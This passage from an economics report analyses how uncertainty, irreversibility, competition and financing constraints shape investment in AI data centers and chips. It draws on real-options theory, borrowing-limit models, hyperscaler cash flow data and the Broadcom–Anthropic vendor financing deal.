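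One way to model ambiguity aversion is to have investors judge each plan by the worst probability they consider plausible. Suppose investors in the small economy, where the break-even probability is 3.7%, think the chance of success could be anywhere from 1% to 60%. They would invest if they used the midpoint, about 30%, but not if they used 1%. Ambiguity aversion can thus stop an investment that ordinary risk aversion would hardly affect. It would have much less effect in Potlogea and Ho's test, where even the worst curve leads to 30% automation. A GATE user could approximate a worst-case planner by assigning nearly all of the probability to that curve.

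The best evidence that these attitudes affect investment comes from households. Stephen Dimmock and colleagues reported in 2016 that about half of the Americans they surveyed disliked unknown odds, while more than a third preferred them. People who disliked unknown odds were less likely to own stocks, but more likely to own shares in their own employer, perhaps because the company felt familiar. If professional investors are similar, ambiguity aversion would discourage outsiders from funding AI much more than it would discourage the people already building it.

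## Irreversible investment and the value of waiting

Even an investor who cares only about average returns may have reason to delay investing. A company can't undo the construction of a data center if customers fail to appear, but it can often wait a year to see whether they do. Economists call the right to invest later a real option. It resembles a stock option, which lets its owner buy a share at a set price but doesn't oblige them to.

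Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, starting immediately and with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds, and the interest rate is 10%.

The factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit in today's money is $386. By waiting, the company loses $100 of sales this year, but it gains $73 by paying for the factory later and $114 by avoiding the risk of owning a factory worth only $550.

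### The threshold for investing

In Pindyck's example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel solved the problem in 1986 for a project whose value never stops changing, and Avinash Dixit and Pindyck made the result widely known in a 1994 book. The company should invest once the project's value reaches

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

where

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/σ² + √[((r − d)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

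I is the cost of the project and r is the interest rate. The payout rate, d, is the yearly income from a finished project as a fraction of its value, which is what the company gives up by waiting. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in the project's value. Pindyck notes that d can also include losses to competitors that expand in the meantime. With the interest rate at 4%, the project's value must reach these multiples of its cost:

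| Volatility | Payout rate of 4% | Payout rate of 8% | Payout rate of 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

At a payout rate of 4%, a project worth twice its cost earns 8% of that cost in its first year. A company that follows the formula at 20% volatility therefore demands twice the return it would require if it simply compared value with cost. This may be one reason the chief financial officers in Graham's survey set hurdle rates so far above their cost of capital.

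*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) compares the investment threshold to a monopolist's price. A higher threshold brings a larger profit on the project but a longer wait, just as a higher price brings a larger profit on each sale but fewer sales.

Several of the formula's assumptions fit AI badly. The formula assumes that the company knows the project's cost and can't recover any of it, that the opportunity never expires, that no rival responds, and that the project earns income as soon as the company pays for it. It also assumes that the project's value moves in small, unpredictable steps, without the sudden jumps that an AI breakthrough might cause, and that the company learns simply by watching that value change.

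### Resale, rental and reuse

A data center is partly reversible, because its components have other uses. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate the cost of a modern AI data center at $4.5 million for each rack of 72 Nvidia chips, excluding any dedicated power plant:

| Component | Share of cost | Options if demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
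| Server racks | 67% | Resell, rent out or use for simpler work, but quickly |
| Electrical systems | 12% | Keep for later chips or other computing |
| Cooling | 8% | Keep if later equipment has similar needs |
| Building | 5% | Keep or lease to another company |
| Land | 3% | Keep or sell |
| Other | 5% | Varies |

In Pindyck's example, the company should build immediately if it could resell the factory for at least $740 after the price of widgets fell. But nobody would pay more than $550, because a buyer would face the same low price. Chip owners would have the same problem if demand for AI fell everywhere, because many would try to sell at once. A company that loses only one customer can rent its chips to another, so investment in chips is much more reversible for a single company than for the industry.

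Because chips lose value quickly, a surplus doesn't last long. If 30% of chips wear out each year, as in GATE, a stock 40% too large shrinks to the right size within a year once its owners stop buying. Growing demand absorbs the surplus even sooner. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument to investors in October 2025, saying that if Meta overbuilt, it could slow construction and grow into its capacity. The owners would still lose money while chips sat idle.

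A rack may also earn back its cost quickly. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack, compared with running costs of about $190,000. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a payback period of roughly one year, though this estimate is quite uncertain.

With these figures, the investment is worth roughly 1.9 to 3 times its cost if rents fall steadily by 45% a year, the rate at which GATE's chips lose value, and investors require a 9% return. If delay costs only 4% a year, that is about enough to meet the threshold for building now at 20% volatility, though not at 40%. But customers with long contracts get discounts, and at half the lowest quoted rent the investment would at best break even.

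Lease terms can make a tenant's commitment more reversible. Large tenants often sign for ten years or more, but Meta's lease on its Hyperion data center in Louisiana initially lasts only four years, with options to extend. Meta also guaranteed part of the site's value, however, so leaving could be expensive. Some leases let the tenant leave if the landlord delivers late. In February 2025, analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, in some cases citing delays to buildings or power. They later said that Google and Meta had taken over some of that capacity.

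Microsoft could leave easily because others wanted the space. In a general slump, a break clause would protect the tenant by moving the loss to the landlord, and the economy would have just as many unwanted data centers.

### Rivals and construction times

A company can wait only if the opportunity will still be there. In Pindyck's example, a 22% chance that a rival would take the whole market during the year would be enough to make building now the better choice.

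Preemption means investing early to keep rivals out. Grenadier (2000), in *Option Exercise Games*, criticizes standard option models for leaving it out, and argues that fear of preemption can make property developers build much earlier. Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, study two companies that each want to be first but also benefit when the other invests. Greater uncertainty can make the leader invest sooner, because it can raise the value of leading by more than the value of following.

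Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the idea to a race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything and a failed launch harms both companies equally. Waiting doesn't protect a company from a catastrophe that its rival causes. The possible harm therefore doesn't affect the decision, however large it is, and both companies launch too early. Tan finds that holding the launching company liable for the harm, or sharing the prize, could restore the incentive to wait.

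That conclusion depends on the loser getting almost nothing. Sales of today's models look different, because new leaders quickly replace old ones. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of programming work on OpenRouter halves in nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes seven months to halve and its share of translation doesn't decline. A late company can still win customers with a better model. But delaying a finished model by even a few months would be expensive in programming, the largest use on OpenRouter.

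Executives mostly describe waiting as riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai of Google said in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. These statements are weak evidence about returns, since both men were defending their own spending, but they show that the companies see waiting as risky. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls some of this spending defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Such spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

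Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described both risks. Carpinelli and colleagues cite his remark that after demand has grown by around 1,000% a year for two years, nobody can usefully forecast demand for the next year. A company that builds too little might have to ration access, raise prices or send customers to weaker models, and it could lose customers to competitors.

When construction takes years, a company that waits for strong demand before building can't serve that demand until years later. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, model an electric utility that bears a cost for both shortages and idle capacity. When a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the utility wait longer and then build a larger plant. When it takes eight years, more uncertainty makes the utility start slightly earlier and build a smaller one. Bar-Ilan and William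 Strange had found a similar effect on timing in 1996. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, which uses a version of their model, finds that uncertainty leads to earlier investment only when the construction delay is long enough.

For AI, the argument for starting early is stronger for chip plants and grid connections than for data centers that developers can finish in a year or two. A company can secure land and power early and order chips later. Carpinelli and colleagues put land, buildings and electrical systems at only about a fifth of the cost, and later generations of chips can use them too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2025 that he had slowed some construction partly to avoid years of depreciation on a single generation of chips.

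### Learning by waiting or by building

Waiting is useful only if it brings information. Some information arrives without effort, such as a new tax law, the price of next year's chips or a rival's sales. But a company may have to build something to learn whether a new training method works or whether its own customers will pay for the result.

A small first stage can be worth more than its own returns if it reveals whether a larger investment will succeed. Suppose a $10 billion data center program has a 20% chance of being worth $30 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. It loses $4 billion on average, so the company should reject it. Now suppose a $1 billion pilot would earn $0.4 billion and reveal whether the full program will succeed. The pilot loses $0.6 billion by itself, but it gives the company a 20% chance to make $20 billion from the full program, for an average gain of $3.4 billion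 overall.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Full deployment requires a payment that the company can't recover, but a company that waits learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organization. A pilot lets the company learn this without committing fully. Uncertainty can therefore encourage small investments while discouraging large ones. Dixit and colleagues find a related result for research or advertising that makes a project's value grow faster. When the future is more uncertain, the company should spend more on this work relative to the project's expected value.

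AI developers already work in stages. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from training runs that used at most a thousandth as much computation. But a small run may not show whether a much larger one will produce a commercially useful skill, and test scores don't measure what customers will pay. In the example, the pilot isn't worthwhile if it costs more than $4.4 billion. If only an enormous training run can show whether full automation is possible, investing in stages loses most of its advantage. Waiting does too, unless somebody else pays for the run.

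### Evidence from companies and canceled projects

Studies of ordinary investment support the theory, although the effects vary in size. Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen (2007) estimated that moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty roughly halved the first-year response of British manufacturers' investment to a change in demand. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) also finds that uncertainty reduced investment at American manufacturers. It finds no sign of an effect from risk that shareholders can't diversify away, which favors irreversibility over risk aversion as the explanation. For whole economies, *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* (Pindyck and Solimano, 1993) finds only a moderate effect, which was largest in developing countries.

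Delaying investment can also produce a surge later. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models companies that stop investing while they are unsure about a tax change, then carry out the postponed projects once the government decides. A fall in data center spending before a major policy decision therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that companies had lost confidence in AI.

Recent data center cancellations provide little evidence that investors are choosing to wait, because in most cases the developers wanted to build and residents objected. Community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to figures from the climate company Relae cited in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion. TechRadar's *59%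 of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives $130 billion for projects canceled or delayed in the first quarter. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the second includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

Microsoft's canceled leases are better evidence of a company using its option, since nobody forced it to cancel. But Google and Meta were interested in the same capacity, which suggests that the reasons were at least partly specific to Microsoft.

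### Adding the option to a growth simulation

A modeler could include the option by giving each simulated company one large project and comparing two choices every year:

value of the opportunity = the larger of (V − I) and (average value of the opportunity next year) / (1 + r)

The program would also need random changes in demand or technology, a resale price for used chips, and rivals that might invest first. Abel and Eberly, in *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, show how to model resale. When used equipment sells for less than new equipment, companies buy if Tobin's q is above one critical value, sell if it is below a lower one, and do nothing in between.

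GATE's planner can't turn chips back into consumption, so its investment is irreversible. But waiting has no option value under perfect foresight, because the planner has nothing to learn. Turning on the model's uncertainty setting changes this only slightly, because the planner learns only by training larger models rather than by waiting.

The planner can also increase spending gradually, buying a few more chips each year, while a real company may have to commit to a whole campus before it knows how many customers it will have. Small steps don't entirely remove the value of waiting. In an earlier model by Pindyck, a company that adds capacity one unit at a time still builds much less under moderate uncertainty than it would if investment were reversible. But the planner can also use any surplus chip for whatever the world most needs, whereas a company that loses its main customer may have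 no profitable use for its chips. A model with a single planner therefore understates the value of waiting for an individual company. It also leaves out competition from rivals, the main pressure on that company to build early.

A modeler who wants to keep smooth choices could raise the return that investors require. If delay costs 24% a year, the threshold is 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost at volatilities of 20% to 40%. Raising the user cost of chips by the same factors would reduce the AI capital that companies want in Wachter and Wachter's model by roughly 13% to 40%, which is substantial but far too little to explain the gap between GATE's first-year investment and actual spending. The option to wait matters most for moderately profitable projects. In the small economy where spending 40 adds 100 to output every year, the extra output is worth 50 times its cost at a 5% discount rate, well above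 every threshold in the table.

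## Cash flow, debt and vendor financing

A company must pay for a data center with its own cash and whatever outside investors will provide, whereas the planner in GATE can redirect any part of world output.

### When every good project finds money

In 1958, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that under ideal conditions, a company's value doesn't depend on how it raises money. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and everyone agrees it will be worth $110 million. A company can borrow the $100 million or sell new shares for that amount. Either way, the new investors get what they paid for and the existing shareholders gain $10 million, so even a company with no cash could build the data center.

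Those conditions include no taxes, no bankruptcy costs, and managers and investors who have the same information. A modeler who assumes them can ignore how an investment is financed and consider only whether it is worthwhile.

Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in 1984 that a company can pass up a profitable project because its managers know more than investors about what the company is worth. Suppose a company wants to sell shares to build a data center that costs $100 million and would be worth $110 million. Only the managers know whether its existing business is worth $150 million or $50 million. Investors think both are equally likely, so they value the business and the data center together at $210 million and ask for 48% of the shares in return for $100 million. If the business is really worth $150 million, the existing shareholders would end up with 52% of $260 million, or $136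 million. That is less than the $150 million they would have without the data center, so the managers cancel it. If the company had $100 million of its own cash, it would build the data center. AI developers probably have this problem more than most companies, because they know far more than outsiders about what their next model can do.

Hidden information is less of a problem for debt because the repayment is fixed, but lenders have to allow for default. Suppose safe bonds pay 5% and a borrower has an 8% chance of defaulting within a year. A lender who would recover 90% of the loan after a default needs to charge 6.3%, and one who would recover half needs to charge 9.8%.

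Lenders can't always make up for risk by charging a higher interest rate. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss argued in 1981 that high rates drive away safe borrowers and encourage the rest to take bigger risks. A lender may therefore refuse a loan even to a borrower willing to pay a higher rate.

### A limit on borrowing

If lenders fund a share L of each purchase, the buyer has to pay the rest from its own cash, C:

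largest purchase = C / (1 − L)

In *Credit Cycles* (1997), Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore explain such a limit by assuming that lenders can count only on what they could seize. For a one-year loan, L is then the asset's value next year divided by one plus the interest rate. At 9% interest:

| Asset | Value of $1 of it after a year | L | What $1 of cash buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land that holds its value | $1.00 | 92% | $12 |
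| AI capital in Wachter and Wachter's model | $0.75 | 69% | $3.20 |
| Chips in GATE | $0.55 | 50% | $2.00 |
| The same chips, at half price in a slump | $0.28 | 25% | $1.30 |

Chips are poor collateral because they lose value quickly. Lenders will offer larger loans if these are also backed by a customer's long-term contract or a richer company's guarantee, and much AI borrowing now involves one or both.

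In the small economy where 40 of computing power doubles output from 100 to 200, suppose that an investor has cash of 1 in the first year and 20% more each year after that. Ignoring interest and repayments, the limit on borrowing determines when total spending passes 40:

| Share that lenders fund (L) | Total passes 40 in |
|---|---|
| 0 | Year 13 |
| 0.3 | Year 11 |
| 0.6 | Year 8 |
| 0.8 | Year 6 |
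| 0.975 | Year 1 |

The computing power earns nothing until output doubles, so the investor would have to pay interest out of the same cash. With L at 0.6, 5% interest delays the doubling by a year, and 15% interest delays it by three years, more than half of the time that borrowing saved.

Without loans, this investor spends 1, then 1.2, then 1.44, the same as a rule-follower whose spending grows 20% a year. But the investor might be an optimizer who would spend all 40 at once if anyone would lend the money. The two can't be distinguished by their spending alone, but they would respond differently to a gift of 10. The rule-follower would ignore it, while the optimizer would invest it immediately and, with L at 0.6, buy 25 of computing power. The growth rates in Davidson's model could therefore describe far-sighted investors who are short of cash. If so, the rates would no longer predict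 spending once credit became easier or harder to get.

Credit also matters when only some investors look ahead. Without loans, optimizers with a tenth of the small economy's income mostly waited for others to build. If lenders funded 90% of the purchase, those optimizers could pay 4, borrow 36 and build everything in year one. Their share of the extra output would be 10 a year, enough to repay the debt at 5% interest in just over four years. The lenders would have to consume 36 less that year, because the economy as a whole still can't borrow.

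### The financial accelerator

Suppose a company owns assets worth 100 and owes 60, so its stake is 40. If the assets lose 10% of their value, the stake falls to 30. If debt can be at most 60% of assets (L = 0.6), a stake of 30 supports only 75 of assets, so the company has to sell 15 or find new shareholders. If similar companies sell at the same time, prices fall further and they all have to sell more. In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, this spiral turns small shocks into large swings in land prices and output.

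Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist call this kind of amplification the financial accelerator. In their 1999 model, lenders keep lending but charge a premium that rises as the borrower's own stake shrinks. When the central bank raises interest rates, investment falls nearly twice as much as it would without this effect. The same process speeds up booms, because rising asset prices allow companies to borrow more and buy more assets.

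In a growth simulation with a financial accelerator, a modest disappointment about AI could cause spending to collapse. Neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model can produce this result, because neither includes lenders.

### Whether cash flow causes investment

If companies can't easily raise outside money, their investment should rise with their own cash flow. Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen tested this on American manufacturers in 1988. An extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents of extra investment at companies that paid low dividends, compared with 23 cents at companies that paid high ones. The researchers concluded that the low-dividend companies were keeping their cash because they couldn't easily raise more.

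Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales disputed this in 1997 after reading the annual reports of 49 of those low-dividend companies. Most could have invested more, and investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies with the least trouble raising money. Strong cash flow can also be a sign of good prospects, which would raise investment even if credit were unlimited.

Owen Lamont got around the second problem by studying oil companies after oil prices crashed in 1986. The companies cut investment even in their businesses unrelated to oil. The prospects of those businesses hadn't changed, so the loss of cash was the likely cause. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon similarly pay for data centers partly with money from advertising and retail. A slump in advertising or retail might therefore reduce AI investment even if demand for AI stayed strong.

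### Spending more than operations bring in

For the first years of the AI boom, the largest owners of data centers, known as hyperscalers, could pay for construction from their operations. By the third quarter of 2026, several no longer could. The table gives their free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
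|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43.5 | 77 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | – | 45.2, including leases | 18.6 |

Most of these figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results. Amazon's capital expenditure, which includes warehouses, comes from *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report on their financing plans. For Amazon and Alphabet, cash from operations is the sum of the other two columns.

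The four companies together spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in, roughly an eighth of their capital expenditure for the quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts that expenditure at more than $210 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From*, writes that the five biggest technology companies can't cover their spending from operations alone, but Microsoft still covered its own that way.

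Some differences between companies are temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up stocks of its own AI chips. Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion, but some outside suppliers of computing capacity delivered late, so its free cash flow was higher than it would otherwise have been. Amazon's position is less likely to be temporary, since its free cash flow over 12 months fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion and it expects to spend much more in 2027.

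The rating agency S&P forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will each have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and won't recover until 2029, as reported in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). Matt Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, similarly expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 (*Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill, 2026).

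If the hyperscalers' capital expenditure that year is about $1.3 trillion, as S&P expects, outside money or savings would have to cover about 15% of it. In the borrowing constraint, that is an L of 0.15, far below the 0.5 that even GATE's chips would support. But that share leaves out what other companies borrow to build data centers that the hyperscalers then rent. Both forecasts also depend on growth in capital spending slowing by about 2028. S&P assumes that revenue will start to grow faster in the same year. If it doesn't, companies will need to borrow for longer or build less.

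### Bonds, shares and leases

By Brill's count, Amazon sold about $99 billion in bonds in 2026, Alphabet $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. He writes that Microsoft sold none, but ServerNews reports that Microsoft announced a $25 billion sale that it expected to complete on November 4. By the end of August, the six companies that S&P follows had raised more than $400 billion in debt and new shares, almost all of it for AI infrastructure, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), a Chinese article on credit risk in the AI boom.

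In one week around the end of October, four companies announced plans to raise another $131 billion. Amazon arranged to borrow up to $80 billion against the equipment it will buy between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. Oracle planned to sell $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes, on top of a $20 billion share sale it had already completed. Selling shares dilutes existing owners but can't bankrupt the company, which suits Oracle because it has heavy debts.

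Leases are a less visible form of financing. A company that agrees to rent a data center for ten years has promised payments much like those on a loan, but under accounting rules the lease doesn't appear on its balance sheet until it begins. ServerNews puts the actual debts of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $1.64 trillion, far more than they report. Totals like this depend heavily on which contracts count as debt, since companies can cancel or renegotiate some of them.

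Companies can also borrow through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project, as Meta did for its Hyperion data center. The vehicle, which the investment firm Blue Owl mostly owns, sold about $27 billion of bonds in October 2025 and will repay them with Meta's rent. The bonds pay 6.58%, roughly a percentage point more than Meta's own long-term bonds at the time. Meta in effect pays the extra point to keep the debt off its balance sheet and be able to leave early.

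Large companies also lend their credit to small ones. 冀 describes an arrangement in which TeraWulf builds data centers and the startup Fluidstack rents them. Alphabet backs part of Fluidstack's rent and receives a stake in TeraWulf. Lenders can then treat Fluidstack's lease almost as if Alphabet had signed it.

Nvidia provides similar support on a larger scale. The total in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* appears to include Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers. Those commitments carry a different risk from guarantees of customers' debt, although a slump in demand would make both expensive.

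Nobody knows how large these promises are in total. Mark Habib of S&P said in October that there is probably "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing", but he had no estimate of the amount (EconoTimes, *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure*, 2026). He also said that some guarantees appear neither in company disclosures nor in the deals that S&P rates (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

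The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed externally, mostly through debt.

### Borrowing against chips and contracts

CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips with borrowed money and rents them to AI developers and cloud companies. Its lenders can seize the chips if it defaults, but they rely mainly on its customers' contracts. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

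Much of the money for companies like CoreWeave comes from private credit, loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. It noted that AI companies paid about the same interest rates as other borrowers. Either lenders were underestimating the risk or stock investors were expecting too much from AI.

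The price of this kind of debt can change quickly:

| Date | Debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Applied Digital, for a CoreWeave data center | 10% |
| June 2026 | Applied Digital, for a CoreWeave data center | 7% |
| June 2026 | CoreWeave's own bonds, when issued | 9.7% |
| Mid-October 2026 | The same CoreWeave bonds | About 15% |
| Early November 2026 | CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 | More than 16% |

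*CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) gives the Applied Digital figures. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) gives the November figure for CoreWeave, which comes from a CNBC report. At a 16% yield, the 2032 bonds trade at a little under 80 cents on the dollar. *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that described October's prices as distressed.

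Lenders demand a much higher yield from CoreWeave than from risky borrowers in general. The average yield on speculative-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively likely to default, was 8.41% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was an 18-month high but just over half of CoreWeave's yield. If safe bonds pay 5% and lenders would recover half of their money after a default, a 16% yield implies up to a one-in-six chance of default each year. The real chance is probably lower, since lenders also want compensation for taking the risk.

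AI investment depends more on whether lenders will lend than on the interest rate they charge. A higher rate has a limited effect on whether chips are worth buying. Raising the required return from 10% to 16% would raise the yearly cost of using a dollar's worth of GATE's chips from 55 cents to 61. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies would then want about 14% less AI capital. But a company that can't borrow at all has to stop expanding once its cash runs out, even if its next data center would be very profitable.

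### A $63 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

Most AI developers lose money, so they can't pay for computing power from profits. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. It has also agreed to pay $125.2 billion to lease Google-designed TPU chips for five years, an average of about $25 billion a year, according to its prospectus, as reported in the Reuters story *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, published by KSL.

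Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, is helping Anthropic pay for them. Economists call this vendor financing, and telecom equipment makers used it heavily around 2000. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the largest deal so far, which works in four steps:

1. Lenders provide $63 billion to a new special purpose vehicle. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which the vehicle must repay first, and about $19.5 billion is junior debt.
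2. The vehicle uses the money to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, with deliveries starting in 2027.
3. Anthropic leases the equipment, and the vehicle repays its lenders from the rent.
4. Broadcom promises to cover some of the loss if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for too little.

The size of the senior loan comes from KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese article by 董 that relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, puts the loan at $42 billion and explains the guarantee. After a default, Broadcom has to pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease payments and the price the equipment sells for, but the guarantee does not cover junior lenders.

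Suppose Anthropic defaults just after delivery with $60 billion of lease payments outstanding, an amount that makes the guarantee equal to the senior debt. If nobody recovers anything from Anthropic itself, the outcome in billions of dollars depends on the resale price:

| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders recover | Junior lenders recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 43.5 | 6.5 |
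| 20 | 23.5 | 43.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 43.5 | 0 |

Senior lenders therefore depend much more on Broadcom's finances than on Anthropic's or on the price of used chips. Broadcom's risk falls as Anthropic pays rent, but the equipment also loses value. If yearly payments are equal and chips lose 45% of their value each year, as in GATE, a default after two years would cost Broadcom about $7 billion, or about $17 billion if a slump had also halved the resale price.

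Vendor financing raises the share of a purchase that lenders will fund, because the seller can accept losses that would make the same loan unattractive to a bank. Broadcom knows more about its chips and their potential buyers than a bank does, and it earns a profit on every chip the vehicle buys. If half of the $63 billion were profit, Broadcom could pay $23.5 billion on its guarantee and still make money on the deal.

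If demand for Anthropic's models falls short, it could cause several losses at once. Anthropic may miss its payments while other AI companies are also selling chips. Broadcom would then have to pay on its guarantee while losing orders from Anthropic, which should become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that can convert into shares, and those notes would lose value too. Certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately, and Anthropic couldn't freely use the $42 billion to pay it.

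Broadcom considers a payment on the guarantee unlikely. It also backed an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic with a guarantee of up to $29 billion. The rating agency Moody's calls Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warns that Broadcom's risk would rise if it did several such deals in quick succession.

### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

In October, shareholders began to punish heavy spending. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell after its free cash flow turned negative, even though its results looked strong at first glance. A week later, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day loss ever, after the company reported that its cloud revenue had doubled. Disappointing advertising revenue contributed to that fall, along with AI spending.

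The selling then spread. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters attributed the drop to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip company shares fell by a quarter over October and November.

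A financial accelerator would turn this decline into lower investment, but there was little sign of that by early December. By Fitzgerald's count, at the end of October the four largest spenders planned capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, almost the same as in July. But most of the decline came later, and companies can't easily cancel projects they are already building. Their plans for 2027 will be the first useful evidence.

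Companies that sell shares to pay for construction are more exposed to falling share prices. If its share price falls 25%, a company has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. That affects Oracle and would affect Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in late October.

### The case that credit is still plentiful

Brill argues that the companies can afford their debts. Hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while annual EBITDA, which is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, has risen by $323 billion. The extra debt is only slightly more than one year of the extra earnings. But EBITDA leaves out the cost of chips wearing out, one of the largest costs of an AI data center, so the comparison makes the debts look easier to afford than they are. Brill also has an interest in the question, because Invesco may own the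 debt of companies he discusses.

Market prices support him more convincingly. In late November, the credit spread, which is the extra yield on corporate bonds over government bonds, was below 0.8 percentage points for companies with good credit ratings. 冀 reports that Goldman Sachs considers this spread close to its lowest since 2000. S&P's Li Chang also sees little sign that AI companies are taking funding from other borrowers. Global bond sales by non-financial companies outside technology are growing by about 7% a year. Hyperscalers' own spreads widened between September 2025 and July 2026, but from a very low level.

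The rating agencies are worried but have mostly not acted. On October 30, S&P lowered Meta's outlook from stable to negative, which means a downgrade has become more likely. Amazon and Meta have come close to the debt levels at which S&P would downgrade them. When asked whether falling AI bond prices meant S&P's ratings were too high, Habib saw no need to change them yet. He considers disappointing profits the main risk.

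### Where money has run short

Weaker borrowers have had trouble raising money. According to 董, Morgan Stanley struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center that the cloud company Lambda operates, even after roughly doubling the yield. Banks had already promised so many AI loans that some were selling loans at a loss to make room for more. AI infrastructure accounted for 20% of speculative-grade bond sales in 2026, up from 5% in 2025, so lenders who want to spread their risk have less room to buy more.

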